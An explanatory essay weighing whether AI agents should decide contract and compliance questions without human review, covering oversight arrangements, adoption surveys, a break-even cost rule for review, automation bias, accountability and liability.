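# Should AI agents decide legal and compliance questions without human review?

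## What the review step is and which decisions it covers

The review step is the point at which a person must approve, change or reject an AI agent's decision before it takes effect. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act on the result, for example by sending, signing, filing, approving or blocking something. Companies, law firms, courts and public agencies now use agents to read contracts, apply regulations and internal policies, and act on what they find. People in these institutions disagree about whether someone should have to approve each decision first.

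Suppose a manufacturer buys steel brackets under a three-year contract. The supplier asks whether the contract lets it raise its prices by 4%, and encloses an invoice at the new price. The manufacturer's AI agent finds the pricing clause, which allows one increase a year, no larger than the rise in a published price index, on 60 days' written notice. The agent looks up the index, which has risen 4.3%, and compares the date of the supplier's notice with the date of the invoice. It then replies that the contract allows the increase and approves the invoice, which is paid that night.

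### Where a person can stand

The manufacturer could have the agent draft the reply and the approval, then hold both until a contracts manager has reviewed them. Having a person approve every decision in this way is called keeping a human in the loop.

The manager could instead monitor the agent's decisions while it replies and pays by itself. The manager can stop a decision and handles the cases that the agent passes on. This is called having a human on the loop. Escalation means passing to a person only the cases that meet a set condition, such as low confidence or an invoice above $50,000.

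A person can also review decisions after the agent has acted. For example, an auditor might recheck fifty of last month's thousand approvals. This is too late to stop a wrong payment, though the company may be able to recover the money. The sample also gives an estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

Finally, the company could have people review a decision only when somebody complains. In the bracket case, this would catch only wrongful refusals, because the supplier will object if the agent wrongly refuses the increase but has every reason to keep quiet if the agent wrongly allows it.

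A company can combine these arrangements, and it can drop the review step while still keeping people involved. An agent that makes payments on its own may still escalate some cases to staff, who may also check a sample of its decisions each month and handle complaints.

### Contracts and compliance, advice and action

Contract interpretation means deciding what a contract's words require or allow in a given situation. A compliance decision is about whether an act, transaction or document meets a law, regulation or internal policy. The bracket invoice raises a question of contract interpretation, which is whether the clause allows 4%. It also raises two compliance questions: whether the supplier is on a sanctions list, and whether company policy lets the accounts department pay that sum without a second signature.

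The difference between contract and compliance questions matters for review because the other side is a counterparty in one case and a regulator in the other. Two parties to a contract both have the text and can correct a misreading themselves with a credit note or an amendment. No supplier can waive a breach of sanctions law, and the regulator may learn of it years later or never. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research systems and commercial products, also separates compliance from advisory and transactional work, and describes compliance tasks as "largely proactive and continuous". A contract question usually comes up because somebody asked it, whereas a compliance agent may check every transaction all day.

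When an AI system only gives advice, a person still has to act on it, but an agent can act by itself. *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings* (Butler, 2026) describes a webinar in which Ankita Upadhyay of Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher and software company, said, "Generative AI gives you an answer. Agentic AI takes an action." Had the bracket agent only answered, someone would still have had to release the payment, and might have read the clause first. Butler warns that an agent's actions can be irreversible, since it can write to a client, file a document or update a record on faulty reasoning before anyone intervenes. It can also repeat the failure silently. Some agents do routine work. In Palm Beach County, Florida, an agent identifies each document that an attorney files with the court, extracts the data and routes it, and has processed up to 5 million documents.

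A compliance officer who follows an AI's advice without examining it has removed the review step, even if the software only answers questions. This seems to be common. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) reports that 40% of the compliance teams surveyed by Enhesa, a seller of regulatory information, always or often act on AI-generated guidance without expert review.

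### Four features of a decision

Legal and compliance decisions differ in at least four ways that bear on whether a person should approve them first.

The value at stake is the most obvious factor, and it is easy to underestimate. A 4% rise on a monthly order of $20,000 costs $800 a month, but if the agent misreads 300 such contracts in the same way, the company loses $240,000 a month.

Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. The manufacturer can ask for an overpayment back with some correspondence, but it can hardly take back a notice of termination once the supplier has acted on it.

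Decisions also differ in how likely an affected person or an opponent is to notice an error. Opposing counsel in a lawsuit reads a brief to find its mistakes. A person who loses a benefit knows about the loss but may not know that the agency misapplied the rule. When an AI agent wrongly clears a payment, there may be nobody outside the company who both knows about the error and wants to object.

The last feature is whether the rule is precise or calls for judgment. If a contract requires "sixty days' written notice", a reviewer can check the agent's answer against a calendar. If it requires "reasonable notice", two competent lawyers may differ, so errors are harder to define, and a reviewer who changes the answer may only be replacing one defensible reading with another.

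| Decision | Value at stake | Can the company or agency undo it? | Who would notice an error? | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a 4% price rise | Small per invoice, large across many contracts | Usually, by credit note | The buyer's own staff, if anyone | Precise |
| End a contract for "material breach" | High | Hardly, once the other party acts on the notice | The other party, at once | Judgment |
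| Clear a payment against a sanctions list | Small to very large | Rarely, once the money leaves | Perhaps nobody until a regulator asks | Mostly precise; matching names takes judgment |
| Refuse a welfare claim | High for the claimant | Yes, but the claimant goes without in the meantime | The claimant sees the refusal, not always the mistake | Mixed |

The features conflict. On three of them, the price rise looks easy to automate. On the fourth it looks like a poor candidate, because the only outsider who sees the mistake profits from it.

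### Visible errors and missing matter

An error of commission is a mistake visible in the output, such as an invented citation or a misread clause. If the bracket agent misreads the notice period as 30 days and accepts a late notice, a manager with the clause open will see that the number is wrong.

An error of omission is something missing from the output, such as an overlooked exception or controlling authority. Suppose that in the second year the parties signed an amendment capping any increase at 2%, and the agent never opened it. The agent quotes the original clause correctly, uses the right index figure and makes no arithmetic mistakes. Its answer is still wrong, and a manager could not find out why from the reply alone.

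In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) concludes from this that review of the output cannot discharge a lawyer's duty "even in principle", because nothing in the output points to what is missing and the only way to find it is to redo the work. That slightly overstates the problem in practice. A manager who negotiated the amendment will remember it, and a checklist with the line "any amendments?" will prompt someone to check the file. But both remedies rely on information from outside the output, which is Williams's point, and searching the file again takes much of the time that the agent saved.

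How much a review step helps depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong AI decisions that a reviewer notices and corrects, and on false overrides, in which a reviewer changes a correct AI decision into a wrong one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, lowers the catch rate. Rubber-stamping, which is approving a decision without really examining it, also lowers it. For example, a manager who has already approved ninety answers that morning may notice an odd date in a contract but trust the agent anyway, which is automation bias, or may approve the answer without opening the contract, which is rubber-stamping.

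Researchers who test the agents themselves often grade each answer against a rubric, which is a list of requirements. The criterion pass rate is the average share of requirements that an answer meets, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks in which the answer meets every requirement. An answer that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95% on the first measure but fails the second. If the missed requirement was to find the amendment, the accounts department should care about the all-pass rate.

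### How far companies use agents in late 2026

Lawyers have adopted AI in general much faster than they have adopted agents. In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), 86% of 300 US in-house legal professionals said their teams use generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025. Ironclad's *State of AI in Legal* (2026), a survey of 822 legal professionals, puts the use of AI for legal work at 92%. Both companies sell legal software.

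The figures for agents are far lower. In *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal*, Warren reports that fewer than 20% of legal respondents to a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey work in organisations with widespread use of agents, while about half say their organisation is planning or considering it. Across all the professions in the survey, which also covered tax firms, risk departments and governments, 15% of more than 1,500 organisations already use agents and nearly a third have no plans to, according to Furman in *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*. Even 15% is a change from September 2025, when a Gartner analyst estimated that under 1% of the world's 5,000 biggest companies used agents for legal work, according to Huber (2025) in *AI agents still need a human in the mix for legal tasks*.

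Compliance departments appear to be further ahead with AI, but estimates vary with the survey and the question. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) covered 193 compliance, risk and audit leaders. Of the organisations that use AI, 52% use agents somewhere, but about 30% of compliance teams do not yet use AI. Only 42% of respondents trust its outputs. Enhesa surveyed 273 decision makers at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees and reported a much higher figure: 76% of teams run AI across the whole compliance function or fully autonomously on at least one core task. Because that figure combines wide use with autonomous use, it does not measure either one. By contrast, Regology's *The State of Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (2026) found that more than 80% of teams still rely on manual processes. A cautious reading is that many large companies have an agent somewhere in compliance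 but people still do most of the work.

Enhesa's survey also found that 37% of teams that skip verification entirely reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of the others. Teams that do not check their AI's work probably neglect other checks too, so the gap is weak evidence that the review step itself prevents fines.

Most professionals who welcome agents want a person to make the final decision. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Contract AI Use Accelerating* (2026) describes a survey by the contract-software company LegalOn, in which 78% of in-house respondents were comfortable delegating first-pass contract review to an agent under an attorney's supervision. One US lawyer told Thomson Reuters that agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far". Corporate Compliance Insights' *43% of GRC Professionals Say AI Makes Their Jobs Harder* (2026) reports that when the merger-data company Datasite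 asked 1,000 dealmakers who should decide whether to sign a deal, 45% wanted an entirely human decision, 33% an AI recommendation that humans approve, and 22% a human decision informed by AI. Ethisphere, which studies corporate ethics and compliance programmes, found that organisations broadly expect human review before anyone uses AI output, but only 32% monitor or audit the use of AI tools.

The companies that sell agents mostly promise human approval too. Harvey, a legal AI company, tells customers that a lawyer should review any final output, and Huber observes that liability for a mistake may then rest with the customer. In Ironclad's survey, 96% said they would use AI more if accountability for errors were clear. Thomson Reuters' *Ethical requirements* presents human checkpoints as a professional obligation for lawyers and describes agentic features as redesigning oversight rather than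 removing it. Omar Haroun, chief executive of the start-up Eudia, told Huber that an expert with an agent will always outperform either one alone. Eudia sells both, having just bought a company with more than 300 employees to check its software's work. Max Junestrand of Legora, a Swedish competitor, said a large financial company was alarmed when Legora's agents and the company's own lawyers reached different results on old merger deals, but the lawyers were wrong. This is one anecdote from a seller, but a reviewer with the power to overrule the agent would have made those results worse.

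### The two cases in short

Those who would remove the review step argue first that it costs too much. An agent gets most decisions on routine contracts right, they say, so a lawyer who approves each one spends paid hours confirming correct answers while the supplier waits. Lawyers also miss errors, especially as their workload grows, and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, so their approval reassures people without protecting them. An agent reads the same clause the same way every time, in every office. Its errors tend to follow a pattern, which an auditor can find by sampling and an engineer can correct for every contract at once. In their view, the company would do better to spend its lawyers' time on those samples and on the few hard cases.

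Supporters of human review argue that when an agent misses an amendment, nothing in its answer shows the error, and it may miss others like it until someone checks. By then the payments, notices and filings have gone out, and some cannot be reversed. The suppliers, employees and claimants affected can also fairly ask who decided and why, and expect a reply from someone with the authority to change the outcome. A company cannot discipline an agent, and a court cannot call one as a witness. A named person who must approve the decision has a reason to read it and can stop it while that is still easy.

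## The economic argument: speed, cost and when a check pays for itself

The economic argument for dropping human review is that once an agent can do a piece of legal work for less than a dollar, the reviewer becomes the most expensive part of the process. Whether the reviewer is still worth paying depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches and what an uncaught error costs.

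### Compliance at almost no cost

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, makes the boldest version of the cost argument, which he thinks strengthens the case for regulation. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) predicts that AI will push the cost of complying with most rules "so close to zero" that legislators can stop counting it. He includes the cost of paperwork, office work and due diligence, even for steps that until now took human judgment. He excludes the cost of changing what an organisation does, which AI would not eliminate. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, the police must still find another way to investigate.

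Ohm reasons that most compliance work is fairly simple legal work, which some US law schools teach in one-year degrees, compared with three years for a full law degree. If AI can do part of a lawyer's job, it should be able to do even more of a compliance officer's. He tests the idea on the EU's AI Act and finds that its duties mostly consist of tracking information, analysing datasets and writing documents, all of which language models can do at least in part. He also cites a trial court in Hamburg, which had to decide when the owner of a picture has opted out of data mining in a "machine-readable" way. The court reasoned that terms of service in ordinary prose could qualify, because current AI can find and understand them, so a web crawler could reasonably read a legal notice by itself.

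Ohm answers sceptics who think AI makes too many mistakes for rote compliance work by arguing that a technology that unreliable surely needs regulating. That may be a fair argument for regulating AI, but it doesn't help a compliance officer decide whether to stop checking the agent's work.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects figures on the cost of compliance. California estimated that complying with its consumer privacy law would initially cost about $55 billion. Financial-crime compliance in the US and Canada costs an estimated $61 billion a year, and HSBC once estimated that such work took the equivalent of a quarter of its US operating budget. Regulatory tasks account for 1.34% of the average firm's labour costs.

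Compliance is expensive, but these numbers don't measure how much of it an agent could take over. Some probably include the cost of changing products and systems, which Ohm sets aside. The 1.34% figure comes closest to measuring office work, and it is a modest share of an average firm's payroll. Savings are likely to be much larger in banks and other heavily regulated businesses than in the economy as a whole.

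O'Keefe and Frazier's main proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a new AI regulation takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. Their example is a law against exporting certain dangerous AI models. It would come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify which models the law covered. The system would have to keep false positives and false negatives to 1% each, cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation and be available to every firm on fair terms. The figures are placeholders. The system would also have to produce a readable summary "for additional human review", so the rule still leaves room for a person to check the result.

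Such a trigger would cap the cost for small firms as well as large ones, and software developers would have reason to expect a market. It could also take effect too late, if dangerous AI arrives before cheap compliance tools do. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) admit that an administration hostile to regulation could delay the finding. They also suggest that regulators might inspect firms less often, or presume compliance, if the firms properly used an approved system. That presumption would reduce a firm's losses from an error, and so weaken its reason to check.

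The two authors, who describe themselves as being on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, are more cautious than Ohm and expect larger costs to remain after automation. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, stand in for people where a rule requires human testers, or shorten a waiting period, such as a rule that a developer hold back a model for six months. Automation also does not recover what a firm could have earned by using its resources elsewhere. The two also differ from Ohm on timing. Some costs will fall only in the future, so legislators still have to decide what to do until then.

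Ohm also lists exceptions. He writes that a rule requiring scrutiny by a board or an oversight committee cannot be fully automated "by definition". The same must be true of a rule requiring a person to approve each of an agent's decisions. A review requirement is therefore one of the few compliance costs that better AI cannot remove, although AI can make each review quicker.

### What a required review does to the savings

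OpenAI's own figures show that human review can offset some of the time and money saved by using AI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including legal work. Experts estimated that a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, or $361 at typical wages. An expert needed 109 minutes, or $86, to assess a model's attempt.

Without any review, GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the professionals. If an expert reviewed each result and did the task by hand whenever the model's version was not good enough, the gain would shrink to an estimated 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper. If the expert could keep asking the model for new attempts, it would be 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper.

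GPT-5 is now an old model, and its work beat the professional's in only 39% of comparisons. A better model would leave much less to redo, but it would not remove the 109 minutes of review. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the same data that a workflow in which an expert reviews everything can be at most 3.6 times faster than the expert working alone, even if the model is always right, because AI does not speed up the review.

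The limit is probably looser for routine contract work. The 109 minutes come from experts grading a task for the first time, and a contracts manager who approves the same kind of invoice every day will be quicker. OpenAI's researchers also left out the time firms spend reviewing work done by people, so their comparison understates the cost of human work.

The economic case depends mostly on how long it takes to check an answer compared with producing one. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from regulated finance and concludes that a tool can pay for itself even under full review if checking takes much less time than producing. Copying fields such as the management fee from a fund document meets this condition, because the reviewer only has to look at the right line. In work that requires judgment, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, so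 little time is saved. Tool design also matters, because a tool that did not report its confidence in its answers gave reviewers no basis for skipping any of them.

By this measure, errors of omission are the expensive ones, because ruling out a missed amendment means searching the file again.

### Cheaper tasks, more tasks

The total legal bill may not fall even where the cost per task does. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute. In a lawsuit, the quality of each side's work counts relative to the other side's. If AI lets both sides file twice as many good motions, neither is closer to winning, and both have paid for the extra motions.

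Their main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when the parties give each other documents. Digital search could have made discovery much cheaper, but there were also far more documents to search, and lawyers could wear down the other side by asking for too much or by burying the useful pages among irrelevant ones. In large cases, Fortune 200 companies reported average litigation costs of $66 million per company in 2000 and $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than a thousand pages for every page that reached trial.

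Contracts have grown longer too, with merger agreements going from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. The legal scholar John Coates thinks the additions address real legal risks. If so, clients got something for the extra length. Curl and colleagues concede that there is too little evidence to say how digitisation affected discovery. This history makes the arms race plausible but doesn't show how much of any future saving it would use up.

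The argument also applies only to some work. The three authors exempt work with no opponent, such as planning an estate. Most of what the bracket manufacturer's agent does should similarly be exempt, because the number of invoices depends on how many brackets the company buys. Ohm sees a version of the same danger even in compliance, because legislators who believe that compliance is free may write rules too complicated for any person to follow.

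The amount of text to review can grow, but people read no faster than before. Even if an agent drafted fifty perfect provisions in an instant, the company would still need time to work out what they meant for its business. Somebody has to approve 88 pages where 35 used to be enough. Curl and colleagues still think people should stay involved, but they say this is a value judgment, not a finding. A company that cared only about cost could look at the same facts and decide to stop reviewing the documents.

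### When a review pays for itself

Instead of settling the matter in general, a company can ask whether review pays for a particular kind of decision. It needs seven quantities:

- p, the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong
- d, the reviewer's catch rate
- L, the loss from an error that nobody corrects
- c, the cost of the reviewer's time
- D, the cost of the delay while the decision waits
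- f, the rate of false overrides, as a share of the agent's correct decisions
- M, the loss from a false override

Without a review, the company loses p·L per decision on average. With one, it pays c and D every time. It still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost p·(1−d)·L on average, and it now suffers the reviewer's own mistakes as well, which cost (1−p)·f·M. Review is the cheaper choice when

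p·L > c + D + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·M

Subtracting p·(1−d)·L from both sides gives the break-even rule:

p·d·L > c + D + (1−p)·f·M

On the left is the loss that the review prevents, and on the right is what the review costs.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) contains a similar rule, under which review is worth its cost when q < 1 − r − c/L. Here q is the chance that the machine is right, and r is the chance that an error remains after review. The two rules agree if delay costs nothing and a spoiled decision costs as much as a missed error. The rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, also includes the cost of the reviewer's mistakes, both false alarms and missed problems.

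An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose the bracket manufacturer's manager spends half an hour on each price-rise request, which costs $60, and the delay costs another $15. She catches half of the agent's errors. She also wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers, and each time the resulting arguments with suppliers cost $500. An uncorrected error costs $5,000, or roughly six months of a 4% overpayment on a $20,000 monthly order. The last row of the table changes only the loss, to $500,000, which might be the cost of wrongly terminating a major contract.

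| AI error rate (p) | Loss per uncorrected error (L) | Loss that review prevents | Cost of review | Net result per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $5,000 | $100.00 | $84.60 | gain of about $15 |
| 3.4% | $5,000 | about $85 | about $85 | break-even |
| 2% | $5,000 | $50.00 | $84.80 | loss of about $35 |
| 0.1% | $500,000 | $250.00 | $84.99 | gain of about $165 |

A company therefore can't use a single accuracy figure to decide when to let an agent act alone. An agent that is right 98% of the time may need no reviewer for price rises, while one that is right 99.9% of the time still needs one for terminations. At the 1% error rate that O'Keefe and Frazier's sample trigger would allow, the manager's review pays for itself only when an error costs more than about $17,000.

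Solving the rule for p gives the break-even error rate directly:

p > (c + D + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

If c + D is larger than d·L, the right-hand side is above 100% and review can never pay for itself. In the example, this happens whenever an error costs less than $150. The rule compares only two ways of using the agent, so it doesn't show that the company should accept a very unreliable agent's answers. The company could also do the work by hand or not do it at all.

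The loss also depends on how quickly someone notices the error. If the accounts department spots every overpayment within a month, L falls from $5,000 to $800, and the manager's review pays for itself only if the agent is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If nobody notices for a year, L is $9,600 and the threshold is under 2%. How long errors last may therefore matter more to a company's decision than how accurate its agent is.

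### What is missing from the rule

The company knows c fairly well but hardly knows the error rate p or the catch rate d. Researchers have measured both rates for some kinds of legal work, but the company needs figures for its own contracts and staff. In the example, the break-even error rate is 3.4% if the manager catches half of the errors, 1.9% if she catches 90%, and 6.7% if she catches a quarter. Proponents of removing review often say that reviewers miss a lot, and by this arithmetic they are right that a weak reviewer is worth less, but that is also a reason to train the manager better or give her more time.

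A company has to check many decisions to show that human review is unnecessary. If an auditor examines n independent decisions and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 3.4% takes about 87 decisions with no errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a figure of 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. For the $500,000 terminations, where the break-even rate is 0.034%, the company would need about 8,800, which is more major contracts than most companies will ever end. These figures assume that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only half would have to examine about twice as many decisions without finding an error.

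The catch rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks, which in turn depends on how much she trusts the agent. Lijo models a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error when there is one, so the first minute of checking finds about a fifth of any errors. If an error takes ten minutes to fix during review but ten hours to undo once it gets past review, that first minute is worthwhile only when the agent is wrong more than 0.85% of the time.

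Above that threshold, a reviewer in the model who knows the agent's true error rate and checks for the ideal length of time lets through wrong answers on 0.85% of tasks, whatever the agent's error rate. If the agent improves from 8.5% wrong to 0.85%, she saves eleven or twelve minutes per task but lets through just as many errors. Better AI therefore makes the reviewed work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is good enough to need no review. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people find errors, but it seems right that companies will tend to use improvements in AI to save time rather than to reduce errors.

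A reviewer who trusts the agent too much also looks productive. In the same model, if she believes that a quite unreliable agent makes a tenth as many errors as it does, she spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task. But somebody later has to spend time on the extra errors, which makes the overall loss 33.5 minutes. Distrusting the agent by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo then ran an experiment in which AI reviewers checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter was ten times more reliable than it was, the reviewer skipped seven of the nine figures it would otherwise have checked. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. Because the reviewers were AI, the experiment supports the logic of the model more than any prediction about lawyers.

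The cost of delay, D, can also change quickly. If one person reviews everything, the queue grows much faster than the workload. In the standard textbook model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and reviews take ten minutes on average, a decision waits an average of 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and more than three hours when she is busy 95% of the time. If a company automates its drafting but leaves its review staff unchanged, D may become the largest term even if it looked negligible in the pilot.

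Rare disasters are harder to account for because L is an average. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $5,000 each and one costs $10 million. The average loss is then about $15,000, and the break-even error rate falls from 3.4% to 1.1%. A company that studied its last hundred errors would have a 90% chance of finding none of the expensive kind, and would then set L at $5,000. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate GPT-5's failures, and the experts called about 3% of them catastrophic. The paper's savings estimates exclude the cost of these failures.

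The rule also treats each decision separately, whereas an agent may misread the same standard clause in every contract that contains it. If a company has 1,000 contracts, a 2% error rate and a loss of $5,000 per error, independent errors would affect about 20 contracts and cost around $100,000. If the agent reads the clause the same way everywhere, there may instead be a 98% chance that no contracts are wrong and a 2% chance that all of them are, at a cost of $5 million. The average loss is the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same result, but only the second case could ruin the company.

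When an agent repeats an error, a reviewer who catches it once can stop it everywhere. If each review has an even chance of exposing the misreading, ten reviews will find it 99.9% of the time, for about $750. The other 990 would barely raise that chance, which favours checking a few decisions early over checking all of them. But this holds only if the reviews are independent. If the missing amendment is in a filing cabinet that neither the agent nor the staff open, all thousand reviews may miss it.

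The rule's most serious omission is who bears the loss. A company that applies it will naturally count only its own losses, but some of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a bank's compliance agent wrongly blocks a florist's account because her name resembles one on a sanctions list. The error costs $5,000, of which only $500 falls on the bank. With an error rate of 4% and the other invented figures as before, review is worth doing because it prevents $100 of harm per decision and costs about $85. But the bank itself saves only $10 per decision, so it drops the review.

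Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this one will grow. In their model, computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying the results depends on scarce human time. As the gap widens, it becomes "privately rational" for companies to use unverified AI output, while the risk builds up elsewhere. They add that companies that automate junior work also stop training future expert reviewers. In the break-even rule, c rises and d falls over the years, and no single company has much reason to prevent it.

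This argument is theoretical and may understate how much AI can lower the cost of checking. A tool that shows the reviewer the exact clause behind each answer reduces c, and Catalini and colleagues include better checking tools among their remedies. The florist's problem does not depend on their forecast, because it arises whenever the company that chooses the process pays for only part of the damage, as was the case at banks long before they had AI agents.

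Catalini and colleagues' main remedy is to make companies pay for the harm their agents do, through liability backed by compulsory insurance or capital reserves. If the bank owed the florist the full $5,000, it would have its own reason to keep the reviewer, or to find something cheaper that worked better. Liability therefore has an advantage over a law that simply requires human review, which would make the bank pay for a reviewer even if she caught nothing. But liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to the decision and the victim has the means to claim. A florist who never learns why the bank blocked her account will not sue, so the bank's L stays at $500. Partly for this reason, Catalini and colleagues want standard incident reports and auditable records, which insurers also need in order to price the risk. They doubt that private insurers could cover the very largest risks.

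## The argument from accountability and fair treatment

If the bank's agent wrongly blocks customers no more often than the compliance officer it replaced, the bank needs a reason other than greater accuracy to pay for a reviewer. Defenders of human review offer three. They argue that someone must answer for the decision, that the florist should be able to hear the reasons for it and dispute them, and that a responsible person should make the choices about vague rules.

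### Nine jobs for one reviewer

In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what that person is supposed to do. The paper distinguishes nine jobs for the person, which the table applies to the bracket manufacturer.

| Job | Purpose | At the bracket manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, allow for unusual circumstances | The manager spots a misread notice period |
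| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | She pays invoices by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people will accept | She explains a refusal to the supplier |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected | A person, not software, decides whether to dismiss an employee |
| Accountability | Bear the legal or moral responsibility | Her name is on the approval |
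| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Company policy requires a signature, read or unread |
| Friction | Slow the system down | The payment waits until morning |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | The company keeps its accounts staff |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | She tells suppliers how to submit a request |

Better AI mostly removes the need for a human to correct its mistakes. The reviewer's other jobs remain, but some are poor reasons to require a review step, and a timer could slow decisions down instead. The jobs can also conflict, since a manager who is there to slow payments down will do badly if her boss judges her by how quickly she clears the queue. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether to delegate decisions to AI. They criticize lawmakers for adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and forgetting that the combination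 has weaknesses of its own.

### Someone to answer for the decision

A manager who is answerable for a contract has a reason to read it. Crootof and colleagues accept that holding her answerable can be fair if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A manager with ninety approvals to get through in a morning has the power to decide but not enough time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who built and run it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

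Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Crootof and colleagues add a 2017 US Navy destroyer collision that killed ten sailors. The crew had lost track of which station controlled the steering, partly because the notice on the screen was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same navigation system on other ships.

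Accidents chosen to illustrate an idea can't show how common the problem is. A contracts manager is also better placed than a reactor operator, because she can open the contract. But she is in much the same position when it comes to errors of omission. If the agent never opened the amendment, she may get the blame for missing something that nobody showed her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), an analysis of how such arrangements fail, likewise concludes that the causes are often outside the reviewer's control, and warns lawmakers against "scapegoating".

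Even a careful reviewer can end up in this position if her workload grows faster than her hours. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time. If the work continues to exceed the time available, some items go unread or all of them get less attention, but the reviewers still have to answer for everything. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff is enough for only 2.6 years. Naito is writing about institutions that anyone can send work to, such as courts and patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The bracket manufacturer decides how many contracts it signs, so it should find it easier to keep up.

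Some people reply that nominal review does little harm if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito answers that the number of serious failures matters more than the rate. If the error rate halves while the number of decisions triples, there are 50% more errors. But some of the extra decisions may be worth having.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that most evidence shows that people are unreliable overseers of algorithms, and that rules requiring them to oversee anyway do damage. An agency can buy a flawed system because it expects a reviewer to catch the mistakes. When the reviewer misses them, the rule has given everyone a false sense of security, and the vendor and the officials who chose the system can blame the reviewer. Green would shift more of the burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. However,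 the sense of security is false only if reviewers miss most errors, and the share they miss probably varies a good deal between a price-rise clause and a fraud score.

### Responsibility without a reviewer for each case

Responsibility could instead rest with whoever gave the agent its authority. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss argue that if an organisation lets an agent act without prior review, the organisation's legal duties should follow from that choice. They say it should limit the agent's authority in advance, and where several companies are involved, they should agree explicitly on who is responsible for what. At the bracket manufacturer, the finance director might authorise the agent to accept increases of up to 5%. The company would then answer for every payment within that limit, and the director, rather than a manager who had never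 seen the invoice, would answer to the company for having set it.

Employers generally answer for their employees' mistakes at work, even when no manager reviewed the work first. Courts may well take the same approach to AI agents. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct. The vendor may be liable too. One court let discrimination claims go ahead against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its tool acted as the employers' agent. A vendor and its customer can divide liability by contract, but the contract doesn't bind consumers or regulators.

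The need for someone to be accountable is therefore a weak argument for having a human approve every decision. Artzt and deVadoss still want human review above clear thresholds, and a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare and other essential interests. They also worry that in a chain of agents, one agent could accept another's mistake as fact, leading to an irreversible action before anyone has reviewed the whole chain.

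### Whether liability is enough

Responsibility by delegation works only if the company expects to pay for the harm. In the florist's case, each wrongful block costs the bank $500 and the customer $4,500. With the earlier figures and an error rate of 4%, the bank breaks even on its reviewer when each error costs it about $4,230. The bank would keep the reviewer only if at least 83% of wrongly blocked customers recovered their full losses. The real share is likely to be much lower, since even customers who learn what went wrong may decide not to sue over $4,500.

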